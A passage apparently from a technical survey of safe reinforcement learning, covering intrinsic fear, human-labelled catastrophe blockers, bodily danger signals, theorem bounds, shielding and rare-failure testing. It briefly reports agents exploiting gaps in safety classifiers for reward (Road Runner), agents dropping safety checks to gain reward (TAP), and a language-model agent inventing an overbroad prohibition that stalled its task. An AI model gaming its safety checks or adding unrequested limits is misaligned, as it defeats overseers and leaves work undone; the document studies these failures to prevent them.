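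The overseer needed little time because the untrained agent kept attempting the catastrophe. After 200,000 frames the agent had mostly learned to avoid it, and ρ rose to about 100,000. If the overseer had started with an agent this careful, collecting the same 120 examples would have taken 110 days of nonstop work. Even at a tenth of a second per observation, which the researchers treat as a lower limit for people, it would have taken two weeks.

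An agent that learns quickly can increase the time a person has to spend labelling. To reduce this time, Saunders and colleagues suggest using an agent that seeks out catastrophes while the overseer is watching, or letting the overseer rest when the agent is far from danger. The second option requires a program that never fails to call the overseer back. They estimate that a person would have to watch for at least a year in Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the agent has to explore many rooms to find all the ledges it could fall from.

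The labour does not have to be repeated for every agent. The Pong classifier also blocked every catastrophe for agents with other designs, including one previously rewarded for causing them.

Road Runner was harder because dying at the right moment lets the player repeat the first level and collect more points there. An early classifier blocked the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent learned to wait for its pursuer in the top right corner of the screen instead. The classifier had probably seen too few examples from that part of the screen, and the death rate rose almost to that of an unprotected agent. If a catastrophe leads to more reward, the agent will in effect search for situations that the labeled examples don't cover.

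Human labels are also biased towards dangers that people can recognise just before they happen. In *Look Before You Leap*, Xu and colleagues added a learned model that predicts the next steps, so the agent can correct its course earlier.

### Danger signals from the body

People react physically to danger without stopping to label it. When a person is startled or afraid, the body diverts blood from the fingers to the muscles and vital organs, and the pulse in the fingertip becomes weaker. McDuff and Kapoor (2018), in *Visceral Machines*, recorded this in four people who each drove through a simulated maze for about 20 minutes. They trained a network to predict the strength of the pulse from the driver's view, then used its output as an extra reward:

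combined reward = λ × task reward + (1 − λ) × predicted pulse strength

In this formula, a higher λ means less fear, the reverse of its role in intrinsic fear. When λ is 1, the agent is a plain DQN. At low values, it stayed safe by barely moving. Middle values such as 0.25 worked best, with agents learning faster and going longer without a collision.

The predicted pulse is never negative, so it rewards the agent for every step it survives. This alone could lengthen episodes, even if the network had learned nothing about danger. However, McDuff and Kapoor found that the pulse reward worked better than a reward based on the distance to the nearest wall, which is also never negative. They suggest that the network also learned about risks such as turning at high speed. For their main results, they used the network for the driver whose pulse was hardest to predict, but they report similar results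 with the other drivers' networks.

In *Neuro-Cognitive Reward Modeling for Human-Centered Autonomous Vehicle Control*, Zhuang, Chang and colleagues (2026) used brain activity instead. They recorded 20 people in a driving simulator and looked for a peak in the brain's electrical activity 300 to 500 milliseconds after the car in front braked. They then trained a network to predict from images whether the peak would be large, which it did with 82 percent accuracy, and penalized the agent when the network predicted a large peak.

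In emergency braking, agents with this penalty averaged a driving score of 79 out of 100, compared with 16 without it. Agents trained on people's choices between pairs of video clips scored 66, and collecting those choices took about 10 hours. The gap between 79 and 66 may be due to chance, because there were only five training runs and their results varied very widely. At a left turn, the brain signal raised the score from 45 to 57.

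The peak was larger when people had to do the braking than when an AI system controlled the speed and they only steered. It is also known to grow with surprise and effort, so it does not measure harm directly. A difficult but safe manoeuvre could produce a strong response, and an odourless gas leak would produce none. The network also works only for the kind of traffic situation it was trained on.

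### How each source can be wrong

| Source | A danger it can miss | A false alarm it can raise |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | A fatal route nobody recorded | Good behaviour that resembles a recorded mistake |
| Predictions | An action the model wrongly expects to succeed | A harmless place the model doesn't know |
| Simulated failures | A hazard missing from the simulator | A failure that only the simulator's physics allows |
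| Human labels | A situation unlike any the overseer labelled | A safe action the overseer blocked by mistake |
| Bodily responses | A hazard people can't perceive | Surprise or effort without danger |

Experience does little to correct these errors, because false alarms keep the agent away from the states that would disprove them, and the agent may discover a missed danger only through the catastrophe the examples were meant to prevent. Comparing sources before deployment can help designers find errors, but only if the sources are independent. A world model trained in a simulator will probably have the same gaps as the simulator, so agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right. If designers also record the source of every example in the danger buffer, they can remove all the examples from a source that proves unreliable.

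## What the theorems guarantee

Lipton and colleagues proved two theorems about intrinsic fear. The first bounds the reward an agent loses to the fear penalty when its danger model is perfect. The second bounds the further loss when the danger model is trained on a finite number of examples. Neither theorem bounds the number of catastrophes.

### The price of well-placed fear

The first theorem compares policies by their average reward per step, η. With a discount factor γ below 1, η is (1 − γ) times the expected discounted return, so it lies between 0 and 1 if every reward does. Let π* be an optimal policy for the original rewards, and suppose it spends at most a share ε of its time in danger states. Let π̃ be an optimal policy once the penalty applies, and let η_F be the average reward after subtracting the penalty. Then

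η(π\*) ≥ η(π̃) ≥ η_F(π̃) ≥ η(π\*) − λε

The proof takes four steps:

1. Suppose an agent follows π* while the penalty applies. It loses at most λ in each danger state and nothing elsewhere, so its penalised average is at least η(π\*) − λε.
2. π̃ is the best policy under the penalty, so its penalised average is at least as high.
3. Removing the penalty can't lower a policy's average, so η(π̃) is at least η_F(π̃).
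4. No policy earns more of the original reward than π*.

Fear therefore lowers the agent's reward by at most λε per step. With the fear factor of 0.5 from the Atari games and an ε of 0.01, this bound is 0.005. With the fear factor of 40 from Adventure Seeker and the same ε, it is 0.4, which in that game is the difference between hovering at position 0.9 and hovering at 0.5. Once ε reaches 0.025, the bound for a fear factor of 40 is 1. No policy can earn more than 1 per step, so the bound no longer limits the loss.

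A designer rarely knows ε, because it describes an optimal policy that nobody has yet. But the first three steps work for any policy, so the designer can use a known one to get a bound. Suppose a conventional controller earns 0.7 per step and spends 0.2 percent of its time in danger states. With λ at 40, the best policy under the penalty earns at least 0.7 − 40 × 0.002 = 0.62 per step.

This guarantee concerns performance and is strongest when λ is zero, because the agent then has no fear to reduce its performance.

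### How often the agent still enters danger

Lipton and colleagues don't state a limit on visits to danger states, but one follows from their inequalities. Suppose the danger model outputs exactly 1 in danger states and 0 everywhere else, and let ε̃ be the share of time that π̃ spends in danger. Its penalised average is then η(π̃) − λε̃, and the last inequality in the theorem becomes

η(π̃) − λε̃ ≥ η(π\*) − λε

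which rearranges to

λ(ε − ε̃) ≥ η(π\*) − η(π̃) ≥ 0

For any λ above zero, ε̃ is at most ε, so with a perfect danger model and complete optimisation, the new policy spends no more time in danger than the limit set for the original optimum.

This limit can still allow many catastrophes. If ε is one in ten thousand, the limit allows a hundred danger steps in a million. A robot that makes ten decisions a second takes a million steps in about 28 hours. If each catastrophe follows five danger steps, the robot could have 20 catastrophes in that time.

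The limit also doesn't cover what happens inside the danger zone, so a policy could enter the zone half as often as the original optimum and fall every time. If the original rewards leave out the harm, the original optimum may be dangerous too, so matching it gives no protection. Thomas and colleagues address that problem by calculating a penalty large enough to make disaster the worst option whatever the other rewards are.

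Discounting weakens the limit further. When γ is below 1, early steps count more than late ones in the shares ε and ε̃. At a γ of 0.99, the first 460 steps, or 46 seconds for the robot above, carry 99 percent of the weight.

### When the danger model makes mistakes

The second theorem compares a perfect danger model, F, with the model that makes the fewest mistakes on N labelled examples. Let L be the average penalised reward that the agent loses by training with the learned model. With probability at least 1 − δ, L is at most of the order of

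λ × (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_plan) × (VC + log(1/δ)) / N + (γ − γ_plan) / (1 − γ_plan)

VC is the Vapnik-Chervonenkis dimension, which measures how flexible a type of classifier is. It is the largest number of points that such a classifier can label in every possible combination. γ_plan is a discount factor, no larger than γ, that the agent may use in training to shorten its planning horizon.

The proof splits the loss into a part from planning with a shorter horizon, which gives the last term, and a part from wrong danger scores. A wrong score changes the penalty by at most λ, and such errors add up over future steps. A result from learning theory then bounds how often the classifier is wrong.

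A shorter horizon turns out to be little help. If w stands for (1 − γ) / (1 − γ_plan), the last term equals 1 − w, so the bound is a weighted average of 1 and the loss at full horizon. Shortening the horizon improves the bound only when the loss at full horizon is above 1, which is more than all the reward the agent could earn. With equal discount factors, and with the constant of 3,200 that Lipton and colleagues use in their proof, the bound becomes

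L ≤ 3,200 × λ × (VC + log(1/δ)) / N

The printed proof drops a factor of 2 near the end, and restoring it doubles the number of examples needed. The proof also adds the penalty where it should subtract it, but this doesn't change the size of the error. One step assumes that rewards are never negative. That stops being true once the agent subtracts the penalty, but the step is unnecessary when the two discount factors are equal.

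### How many examples the bound demands

A VC dimension of 400 is modest for a neural network, since the VC dimension tends to grow with the number of weights and the danger model for Cart-Pole has 769. For 95 percent confidence, δ is 0.05 and log(1/δ) is about 3. If the VC dimension is 400 and the designer tolerates a loss of 0.1, N has to be at least 3,200 × λ × 403 / 0.1.

| Fear factor | Share of states the model may get wrong | Examples with the constant of 3,200 | Examples with an older bound |
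|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 20% | 6.4 million | 36,000 |
| 40 | 0.25% | 516 million | 5.2 million |

The last column uses a classic result that Hanneke (2015), in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning*, restates for any classifier that fits all its training data. With m examples, the error rate is at most

(2/m) × [ VC × log₂(2em / VC) + log₂(2/δ) ]

Here e is about 2.718. This bound has an extra logarithm that Hanneke's theorem removes, but this bound's constant is only 2, so it requires far fewer examples at these sizes.

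The missing logarithm also raises a doubt about the second theorem. Hanneke proved the faster rate for a majority vote among many classifiers trained on overlapping parts of the data, whereas intrinsic fear uses a single network. Rawal and Zhivotovskiy (2026) note in *Majority-of-Three is Optimal* that some classifiers that fit all their data are known to fall short of the best rate. They proved that a vote of three independently trained classifiers achieves it, but with a constant of ten million. With that constant, a fear factor of 0.5 would need 20 billion examples.

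So the huge numbers of examples mostly reflect what is convenient to prove, and a danger model may learn well from far fewer. However, a lower bound that Hanneke cites implies that, in the worst case, any method needs at least about 5,000 examples to reach an error rate of 0.25 percent with 99 percent confidence.

Even a small L can allow a lot of time in danger, because L combines lost reward with added penalties. By the same reasoning as before, an agent with an imperfect danger model spends at most ε + L/λ of its time in danger states, if both shares start from the states that the agent visits. A loss of 0.1 allows an extra 20 percent of its time in danger at a fear factor (λ) of 0.5, and an extra 0.25 percent, or 2,500 steps in a million, at a fear factor of 40. To reduce the extra to one step in ten thousand, the bound with the constant of 3,200 requires 13 billion examples, regardless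 of λ.

### Rare catastrophes and moving policies

The learning-theory result assumes that the examples are independent, correctly labeled, and drawn from the same distribution as the states on which the model will be judged. In the second theorem, that distribution is over the states the trained agent visits. If danger states make up one in ten thousand of those visits, a model that classifies every state as safe has an error rate of 0.01 percent, well within the 0.25 percent allowed at a fear factor of 40.

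Balanced sampling prevents this. If half the examples are dangerous and the model misclassifies 0.25 percent of all examples, it misses at most 0.5 percent of danger states like those in the buffer. The difficulty is collecting the examples. Even under the older bound, a fear factor of 40 requires 2.6 million danger states, or about 520,000 catastrophes at a radius of 5. A fear factor of 0.5 requires about 3,600 catastrophes, close to the number the plain DQN had in Cart-Pole.

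These counts are, if anything, too low. Consecutive states from one run-up to a catastrophe resemble each other, so five of them carry less information than five independent examples. Replaying the same stored states in later batches adds no new examples.

The stored labels don't always match the theorem's definition of danger. Under that definition, a state is dangerous if a catastrophe can be reached from it within a certain number of steps, whatever the agent actually does. The danger buffer holds the states that happened to come shortly before a catastrophe. A robot that passes close to an open stairwell and hits a wall a minute later will store the stairwell states as safe. More data labelled this way makes the model better at predicting the stored labels, but doesn't bring it closer to the F in the theorem.

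The agent's policy also changes as the danger model improves, so the model is trained on states the agent visited under one policy and then applied to states it visits under the next. In an appendix, Lipton and colleagues add a term to the bound to account for this. On the same scale as the rest of the bound, the term is the fear factor λ times the total change in the shares of time the agent spends in each state. If an update moves 1 percent of the agent's time from some states to others, the total change is 0.02, because some shares fall by a total of 1 percentage point and others rise by the same amount. With a fear factor of 40, the extra term is 0.8.

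Collecting more examples doesn't reduce this term. Lipton and colleagues expect it to shrink as successive danger models, and the policies based on them, become more alike. That is reasonable if the agent's training settles down, but an agent that suddenly forgets a danger changes its policy abruptly, so the bound is weakest when a reliable danger model matters most.

### What lies outside both theorems

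Both theorems assume that the agent finds an exactly optimal policy for its penalised rewards. Forgetting is a failure to find or keep such a policy, so the theorems don't show that intrinsic fear prevents forgetting. The only evidence for that comes from the experiments.

The theorems also compare finished policies, so they leave out the harm the agent does while learning. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) use a simple example to show why no learning rule can remove this harm on its own. An agent has two actions it has never tried. One leads to permanently high reward and the other to permanently low reward. The agent can't tell in advance which is which, so it can't safely try or ignore either one. Without prior knowledge, outside help or a way to undo mistakes, no algorithm can guarantee a good result.

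The theorems also leave a gap for dangers that the agent has never stored. The first theorem assumes a danger model that already recognises every danger state. The second counts the model's errors only on states that the agent visits, so dangers in places it never enters don't affect the bound. Suppose a Cart-Pole agent has dropped the pole many times but has never run off the track. The bound can be very small even if the model hasn't learned that the end of the track is dangerous.

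Finally, both theorems assume a single, unchanging environment. If someone moves the furniture or the robot's brakes wear out, the transition probabilities change, and so does the set of danger states. The earlier examples then come from a different decision process, and the theorems don't bound the danger model's error in the new one.

### Limiting harm directly

Other methods have theorems about harm itself. In *Constrained Policy Optimization*, Achiam, Held and colleagues (2017) call intrinsic fear a "heuristic" and contrast it with their own algorithm, which limits the policy's expected cost after every update, including early in training. They first derived an update that always keeps the policy within the cost limit if it starts there. Its steps would have been too small to be practical when the discount factor is close to 1, so they replaced it with one that can exceed the limit, but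 only by a bounded amount. Gao and colleagues later tightened that bound with MICE, though it remains large.

*Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) extends the analysis to a second type of limit. According to the paper, the new bounds also loosen as the discount factor approaches 1, and they don't account for errors in estimating costs from experience. This omission matters because cost critics tend to underestimate harm, as Gao and colleagues found.

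The theorems in this work often don't fully apply to the algorithms that researchers run. Wagner, Kanwar and Ong (2025), in *SB-TRPO*, proved that an idealised version of their update reaches zero cost in any finite environment, along with the highest reward that zero cost allows. The version they can run improves safety and reward only locally, and only when the two goals don't require conflicting changes to the network's weights. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) proves a limit on the probability of failure throughout training. In the experiments, agents still failed when the researchers set the threshold for failure to zero, mainly because the network that estimated the risk was inaccurate early in training.

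A shield does not rely on what the agent has learned. In *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) first calculate the lowest achievable probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from each state. The agent then receives a risk budget, such as 1 percent, and must divide it among the possible next states. The average share must fit within the budget, and no state may receive less than its lowest achievable risk.

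Suppose an action leads nine times out of ten to a state whose lowest risk is 0.2 percent, and otherwise to a state whose lowest risk is 5 percent. The average is 0.9 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.68 percent, which is below the 1 percent limit, so the agent may take the action. The shield rules out an action that always leads to a state whose lowest risk is 3 percent, unless the agent takes it only occasionally, in a random mix with safer actions that averages 1 percent or less.

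Hamel-De le Court and colleagues proved that every policy the agent can follow inside the shield stays within the budget. The guarantee holds even if the policy is untrained, badly trained or has forgotten everything, so it covers the failure that intrinsic fear was meant to prevent. In six test environments, from a grid with 81 states to a version of Pac-Man with more than 100,000, shielded agents stayed within budget throughout training and earned more reward than agents trained with constrained policy optimisation.

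The guarantee requires a finite number of states and a known probability for every transition that matters for safety. The risk budget also applies to each run separately, so an agent with a budget of 1 percent may have about ten catastrophes in a thousand runs.

When the probabilities are unknown, the guarantee again depends on learning. *ProSh* (2025) uses a shield with a learned critic in their place. Its protection during training is only as good as the critic, and the theory covers only deterministic environments. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead begins with a phase in which the agent estimates how its environment works. With high probability, every later policy respects the safety limit. Policies in the first phase can break the limit, but the theorem caps their total violation. The cap grows with the fourth power of episode length and the square of the number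 of states, so it is practical only for small problems.

The agent can also ask a human mentor for help before it acts. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) proved in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* that, in general, any algorithm either keeps asking constantly or is almost certain to cause a catastrophe. But if the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern that an agent could learn in a setting without catastrophes, the agent can ask less and less often while its chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

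In the 2025 paper, Plaut and colleagues extended this result to agents that must also earn reward in a world where mistakes are permanent. Their agent asks a mentor for help when its situation is too unlike those it already knows, so it needs a reliable measure of similarity. Unlike an agent trained with intrinsic fear, it doesn't have to experience a catastrophe to learn about one. But the guarantee takes effect slowly. The bound on the agent's total shortfall relative to the mentor grows with the number of steps raised to the power (2n + 1) / (2n + 2), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. In a task with four dimensions, such as Cart-Pole, the power is 0.9, so cutting the bound on the average shortfall per step to a tenth takes ten billion times as many steps.

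## Testing a fearful agent and recognising failure

No theorem about intrinsic fear guarantees a limit on how many catastrophes an agent will have, so designers have to count them. They also have to check that any improvement comes from the danger model, and that the agent has become safer, not just idle.

### A test procedure

1. Count catastrophes separately from reward. In Seaquest, intrinsic fear raised the score without making the agent safer. Also record how many episodes contained a danger, because an agent that rarely meets one can look safe.
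2. Go on training long after the agent looks safe. In Road Runner, deaths under the early classifier that Saunders and colleagues trained rose only after 16 million frames.
3. Bring back earlier conditions. Coursey and colleagues ran their robot arm through its whole sequence of tasks twice. They count a task as remembered if the agent's expected reward stays within a chosen margin of what it once achieved there. Designers can set a similar margin for catastrophes.
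4. Save many checkpoints, which are copies of the agent's weights at different moments, and test each one.
5. Run the checkpoints with learning on and with learning off, as in the Pong test. Catastrophes that occur only with learning on point to forgetting.
6. Repeat the whole training run with several random seeds. Lipton and colleagues averaged five runs in the two small games and three in Seaquest, according to a figure caption in the 2016 paper.
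7. Train control agents that have some parts of the method but not the danger model.

Intrinsic fear changes several things at once, so a test needs controls to show which change reduces catastrophes. One control agent should receive a larger plain penalty for each catastrophe. Another should receive the same penalty and also replay stored failures more often. If the agent with intrinsic fear has fewer catastrophes than both, the danger model is the likely cause.

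For a fair comparison, the plain penalty should at least equal the total that intrinsic fear subtracts over a typical run-up to a catastrophe. Designers can also try three times that total, in case the smaller penalty is too weak to teach the control agent anything.

A difference between small catastrophe counts could be due to chance. If the control has 20 catastrophes and the fearful agent has 10, the gap has a standard error of about 5.5 even when catastrophes happen independently. Forgetting tends to produce catastrophes in clusters, which makes the uncertainty larger. Comparing totals from whole training runs avoids counting a cluster of ten catastrophes as ten independent pieces of evidence.

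### Why one checkpoint is not enough

A network's choices change much faster than its score does. In *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022) measured the share of states in which a single update changes the action that an agent rates highest. For a typical DQN playing Atari games, it was about 10 percent. Late in training, when the score had stopped changing, it was still about 5 percent. The researchers had asked more than 50 practitioners how many updates a 10 percent change would take, and the median answer was 1,000.

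The changes continued at a similar rate when Schaul and colleagues trained on data from a fixed policy. This supports the suspicion that ordinary updates can damage an agent's avoidance of danger even when its experience hasn't shifted. Most of the changes evidently do little harm, since the score holds steady, but one of them may occur in a state where a wrong action would be catastrophic.

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, studied the same instability in simulated robots. They made many copies of one checkpoint, updated each copy once with a different batch, and measured the spread of the returns. Designers could count catastrophes instead, though they would need to run test episodes for every updated copy.

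Safety can also collapse partway through training. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) describes language models that learn from automated safety judgements in runs of 300 steps. One model's safety score fell to 0.429 shortly after step 100, while another's fell to 0.530 and ended below where it had started. A test at a single step could easily miss the lowest point.

### How little a clean record shows

If an agent has a catastrophe with probability p in each episode, the chance of N episodes in a row without one is (1 − p)^N. Setting this to 5 percent and solving for p gives about 3/N, which is the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the true catastrophe rate when none occurs in N episodes.

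| Clean episodes | 95% upper bound | Catastrophes this allows in 100,000 later episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 300 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30 |
| 3 million | 0.0001% | 0.1 |

Supporting a claim that the agent fails at most once in a million episodes therefore requires about 3 million test episodes without a catastrophe. If one catastrophe occurs in N test episodes, the upper bound on the failure rate rises to about 4.7/N.

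Drug safety researchers use the same rule when a side effect doesn't appear in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* points out that it also applies to subgroups, such as patients of a certain age. For a robot, the subgroups might be kinds of weather. If 50 of 1,000 clean episodes took place in rain, the bound for rain is 6 percent, compared with 0.3 percent for all episodes together.

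The rule assumes that episodes are independent and carry the same risk. An agent that keeps learning between episodes breaks both assumptions. After 10,000 episodes without a catastrophe, the bound of 0.03 percent applies only to the average risk of the policies that ran during the test. The next update may produce a policy that no longer avoids a danger that earlier policies avoided.

Freezing the weights makes the calculation valid again, but only for one checkpoint at a time. If 50 checkpoints each complete 1,000 clean episodes, the bound for each is 0.3 percent. Pooling the episodes would give a bound of 0.006 percent on the average rate across checkpoints, but a single bad checkpoint could be far above that. The rule also applies to sampling checkpoints. If 50 chosen at random all pass a test, up to about 6 percent of the others might still fail it.

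The simplest solution is to freeze a checkpoint, test it, and release that same checkpoint. If the agent has to keep learning after release, a copy can learn in the background and replace the working version only after passing the same test. Each replacement needs its own set of clean episodes.

### Searching for rare failures

Random testing wastes most episodes on situations the agent handles easily. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained a network to predict from the starting conditions whether an agent would fail. The final agent failed too rarely to provide enough examples, so the network learned mainly from the training records of earlier versions. To find a failure, the method draws many random starting conditions, runs the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeats until the agent fails.

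One agent was a simulated humanoid that had to stand without falling. In the median case, random testing needed 110,000 episodes to find a fall, while the search needed 33. This cut the time from 77 hours to 6 minutes, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor. For a simulated racing car, random testing needed 198 times as many episodes as the search.

Uesato and colleagues also restarted the agents from every situation that had caused a failure during training. This often found failures much faster than random testing, but it found none in one humanoid agent. An agent can learn to handle the cases it trained on and still have other weaknesses, so an agent with a danger buffer needs to be tested on situations outside the buffer too.

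A deliberate search for failures exaggerates how common they are. Importance sampling can correct this. Suppose 1 percent of a car's trips are on ice, where it crashes once in 100 trips, and it never crashes elsewhere. Its true crash rate is one in 10,000 trips. If half of 1,000 test trips are on ice, the car crashes about five times. Ice is 50 times as common in the test as in reality, so each crash counts as 1/50 of a crash. The five crashes therefore count as 0.1 crashes in 1,000 trips, which gives the true rate of one in 10,000.

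With this correction, Uesato and colleagues needed 15,000 episodes to estimate the humanoid's failure rate to within a factor of three at 95 percent confidence, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also compared 50 checkpoints from the humanoid's training. Under random testing, 36 of them never failed, so those 36 could not be ranked. Using the search, they identified the weaker ones and selected a checkpoint more than three times as reliable as the one chosen by random testing.

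The main risk is that the final agent fails in a way its earlier versions did not. The predictor would then give low scores to the situations that cause this failure, the search would rarely test them, and the estimated failure rate would probably be too low. Using the agent's own danger model as the predictor would make this worse, because the test would miss the same dangers the agent does.

Several recent methods reduce this risk by always drawing some tests from ordinary conditions. *Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (2026) does this for a four-legged robot that failed 3.6 times per 10,000 episodes, so random testing would need about 280,000 episodes to collect 100 failures. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) uses a similar mixture to calculate an upper bound on the failure rate instead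 of a single estimate. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) applies the idea to language models, repeatedly shifting its tests towards the kinds of problem on which a model has failed.

An agent that chooses some actions at random can also fail from an ordinary start. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of such rare events in a language model by altering its weights until the event becomes common, then correcting for the alteration. They tested the method on more than 300 kinds of event, some with a probability of one in a billion.

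An altered model may seldom produce some of the original model's failures, and importance sampling can't account for failures that never appear. *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) therefore calculates two estimates from the same batch, one using importance sampling and the other assuming that the logarithm of the failure rate changes linearly as the alteration gets weaker. A large gap between the estimates is a warning that at least one is wrong.

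### Overcaution that sustains itself

An agent may also have no accidents because it has stopped doing its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a DQN to cross a small island without stepping into the water. Early penalties made it underrate almost every position, including safe ones far from the shore. It moved back and forth between two or three squares near the start until time ran out, and did not reach the goal consistently. An agent that also received its distance from the water as an input learned to cross.

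Such an error can last because the agent avoids the experience that would correct it. Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, called this the hot stove effect. The name comes from Mark Twain's remark that a cat that has sat on a hot stove lid will never again sit on a stove lid, hot or cold.

Suppose a robot can take a ramp or a corridor. It slips on an average of one ramp trip in ten, earning −4 when it slips and 1 when it doesn't, so the ramp is worth 0.5 per trip on average. It always earns 0.2 in the corridor. The robot starts with the ramp and abandons it if its own average reward there falls below 0.2. If it first slips on the sixth trip, its average is (5 − 4) / 6 = 0.17, so it switches to the corridor for good. If it first slips on the seventh, its average is 0.29 and it keeps using the ramp.

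The chance of at least one slip in the first six trips is 1 − 0.9^6, or 47 percent. Almost half of such robots therefore give up the better route early, and using the corridor can't change their estimate of the ramp. Robots that overrate the ramp keep using it, so further trips correct their estimate.

Visiting a place less often is enough to produce the same bias. Denrell (2024), in *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs*, considers a learner that samples an option twice, then ten more times if the average so far is positive but only once more if it is negative. Results have a true mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The learner's final average has an expected value of −0.141 and is negative 58.7 percent of the time. The estimate is too low because an unlucky start is averaged with only one more sample, which does little to offset it, while a lucky start is averaged with ten.

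Denrell and March found that slower learning and less reliable recall weaken the effect, but also make learners persist longer with options that really are bad. The danger buffer does the opposite by making recall permanent. An agent that rehearses a false alarm at every step keeps away from the place, so it doesn't learn that the place is safe, as it might if it forgot the alarm and returned.

Avoidance can fade without rehearsal. *Computation in Psychotherapy, or How Computational Psychiatry Can Aid Learning-Based Psychological Therapies* describes an experiment in which rodents could escape an expected shock by jumping a barrier. The shocks stopped as soon as the animals could jump, but the animals still jumped faster and faster over the first 20 trials. Their avoidance lasted for many more trials but had faded by about trial 270.

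A similar mistake appeared in the written instructions of a recent language-model agent. *Learn2Play Bench* (2026) reports a game in which the agent tried to fuse jade with opal and got worthless slag. The system revised the agent's instructions between episodes, and a later version prohibited all second- and third-tier fusions, including combinations the agent hadn't tried. Its score stayed at 83 for the last three episodes. This is one case, but it shows how a single failure can lead to a rule that stops an agent from gathering further evidence.

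Designers can also make an agent overcautious by matching new situations to past failures too loosely, as in FEMA with a wide distance threshold, or by setting the alarm to go off too easily. Sanchez and colleagues compared the second problem to anxiety.

### Controlled re-exposure

Other people, such as friends and bosses, can break the hot stove effect by leading someone to try things they would otherwise avoid, according to a research summary called *Hot Stove Effect*. Designers can do the same for an agent by restarting it in states it avoids and relabelling those that prove safe.

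Under the 3/N rule, showing that the risk in one state is below 1 percent takes about 300 trials without a catastrophe, so checking 100 states takes about 30,000. If the true risk in a state is 5 percent, the agent will have a catastrophe after about 20 trials on average. Re-exposure should therefore be done in a simulator, or on a machine that can reliably be stopped before harm occurs.

*Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) protects the agent with a fixed safety policy that takes over when a critic estimates that the agent is too close to a mistake. The critic can generalise wrongly and rate dangerous states as safe, so the method also measures how far the agent is from known failures. Trials that end in a takeover should not count as evidence that a state is safe.

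Some of an agent's fears can't be tested safely. Plaut (2025), in *Learning When Not to Learn*, proved that when every situation is far from those an agent already understands, it has no safe way to discover which risks are worth taking. His algorithm therefore learns only where it can guarantee that an error won't be catastrophic. This suggests re-exposing a fearful agent first to situations close to those it already understands, and moving to less familiar ones only after the earlier trials cause no harm.

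Optimistic exploration can correct overcaution without anyone choosing each state. In *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025) used a maze with a short path where a guard occasionally appeared and a longer path with a fixed, acceptable cost. A risk-averse agent took neither. They attribute this to the agent overestimating the cost of the longer path. Their solution was to explore with a separate policy that uses higher reward estimates and lower cost estimates where its networks disagree. The agent then found the longer path, but this optimism can also lead an agent into real danger, so the method suits tasks where a few violations are acceptable.

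Mani and colleagues used a network to predict how many steps remain before harm, and gave the agent this prediction as an input rather than a penalty. On four simulated tasks, this made several algorithms learn faster and more safely. The method still requires examples of harm, and an input alone gives the agent no reason to avoid a danger that its rewards leave out.

### Other failures and their repairs

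An agent may give up caution to gain reward. *TAP* (2026) describes language-model agents that can either act on a request at once or check first. Acting at once is usually faster and harmless, but it causes harm in a risky setting that comes up in about 10 percent of episodes. When trained on average reward, the agents stopped checking. On one benchmark, all three models then broke the safety rule in almost every risky episode. Averaged over all episodes, the failure rate would be only about 10 percent, so the test should also report catastrophes per opportunity.

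Whether reward rises or falls as catastrophes increase can help identify their cause. If both rise together, the agent may have found that taking risks increases reward. If reward falls when catastrophes rise, forgetting or a simple mistake is more likely. Saunders and colleagues used this pattern in Road Runner to distinguish occasional failures of their classifier from a strategy that earned more points.

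A warning can also come too late, as it did in Cart-Pole when the danger model flagged only the last five moves before failure. To check for this, designers can plot the danger score against the number of steps left before each catastrophe. They can then restart a competent policy from earlier points in the same episodes to find the last point from which the policy can recover. The danger score should rise before that point.

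Agents trained against a learned safety classifier have also come to exploit its errors.

| Sign | Likely failure | Repair | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent stays near its start or runs out of time | Too much fear overall | Lower λ or correct false alarms | Weaker protection if the fear was justified |
| A feared state has had no recent visits | Self-sustaining avoidance | Controlled re-exposure | Many trials, and possibly a catastrophe |
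| Reward rises but catastrophes per opportunity don't fall | Fear traded for reward | Raise λ or set a limit on harm | Less reward and slower learning |
| The danger score rises after the last chance to recover | Late warning | Widen the fear radius and relabel stored run-ups | More false alarms |
| Catastrophes follow low danger scores | A blind spot or an exploited error | Label the missed cases, retrain, and keep a separate classifier for testing | Repeated labelling |
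| Catastrophes return only while learning is on | Forgetting | Freeze a tested checkpoint | No adaptation to new conditions |

Repairing one failure can cause another. Raising λ to stop an agent from taking profitable risks can make it avoid safe places, and so can widening the fear radius. After any repair that changes the policy, the count of clean episodes for the 3/N rule restarts from zero, because the earlier episodes tested the old policy.
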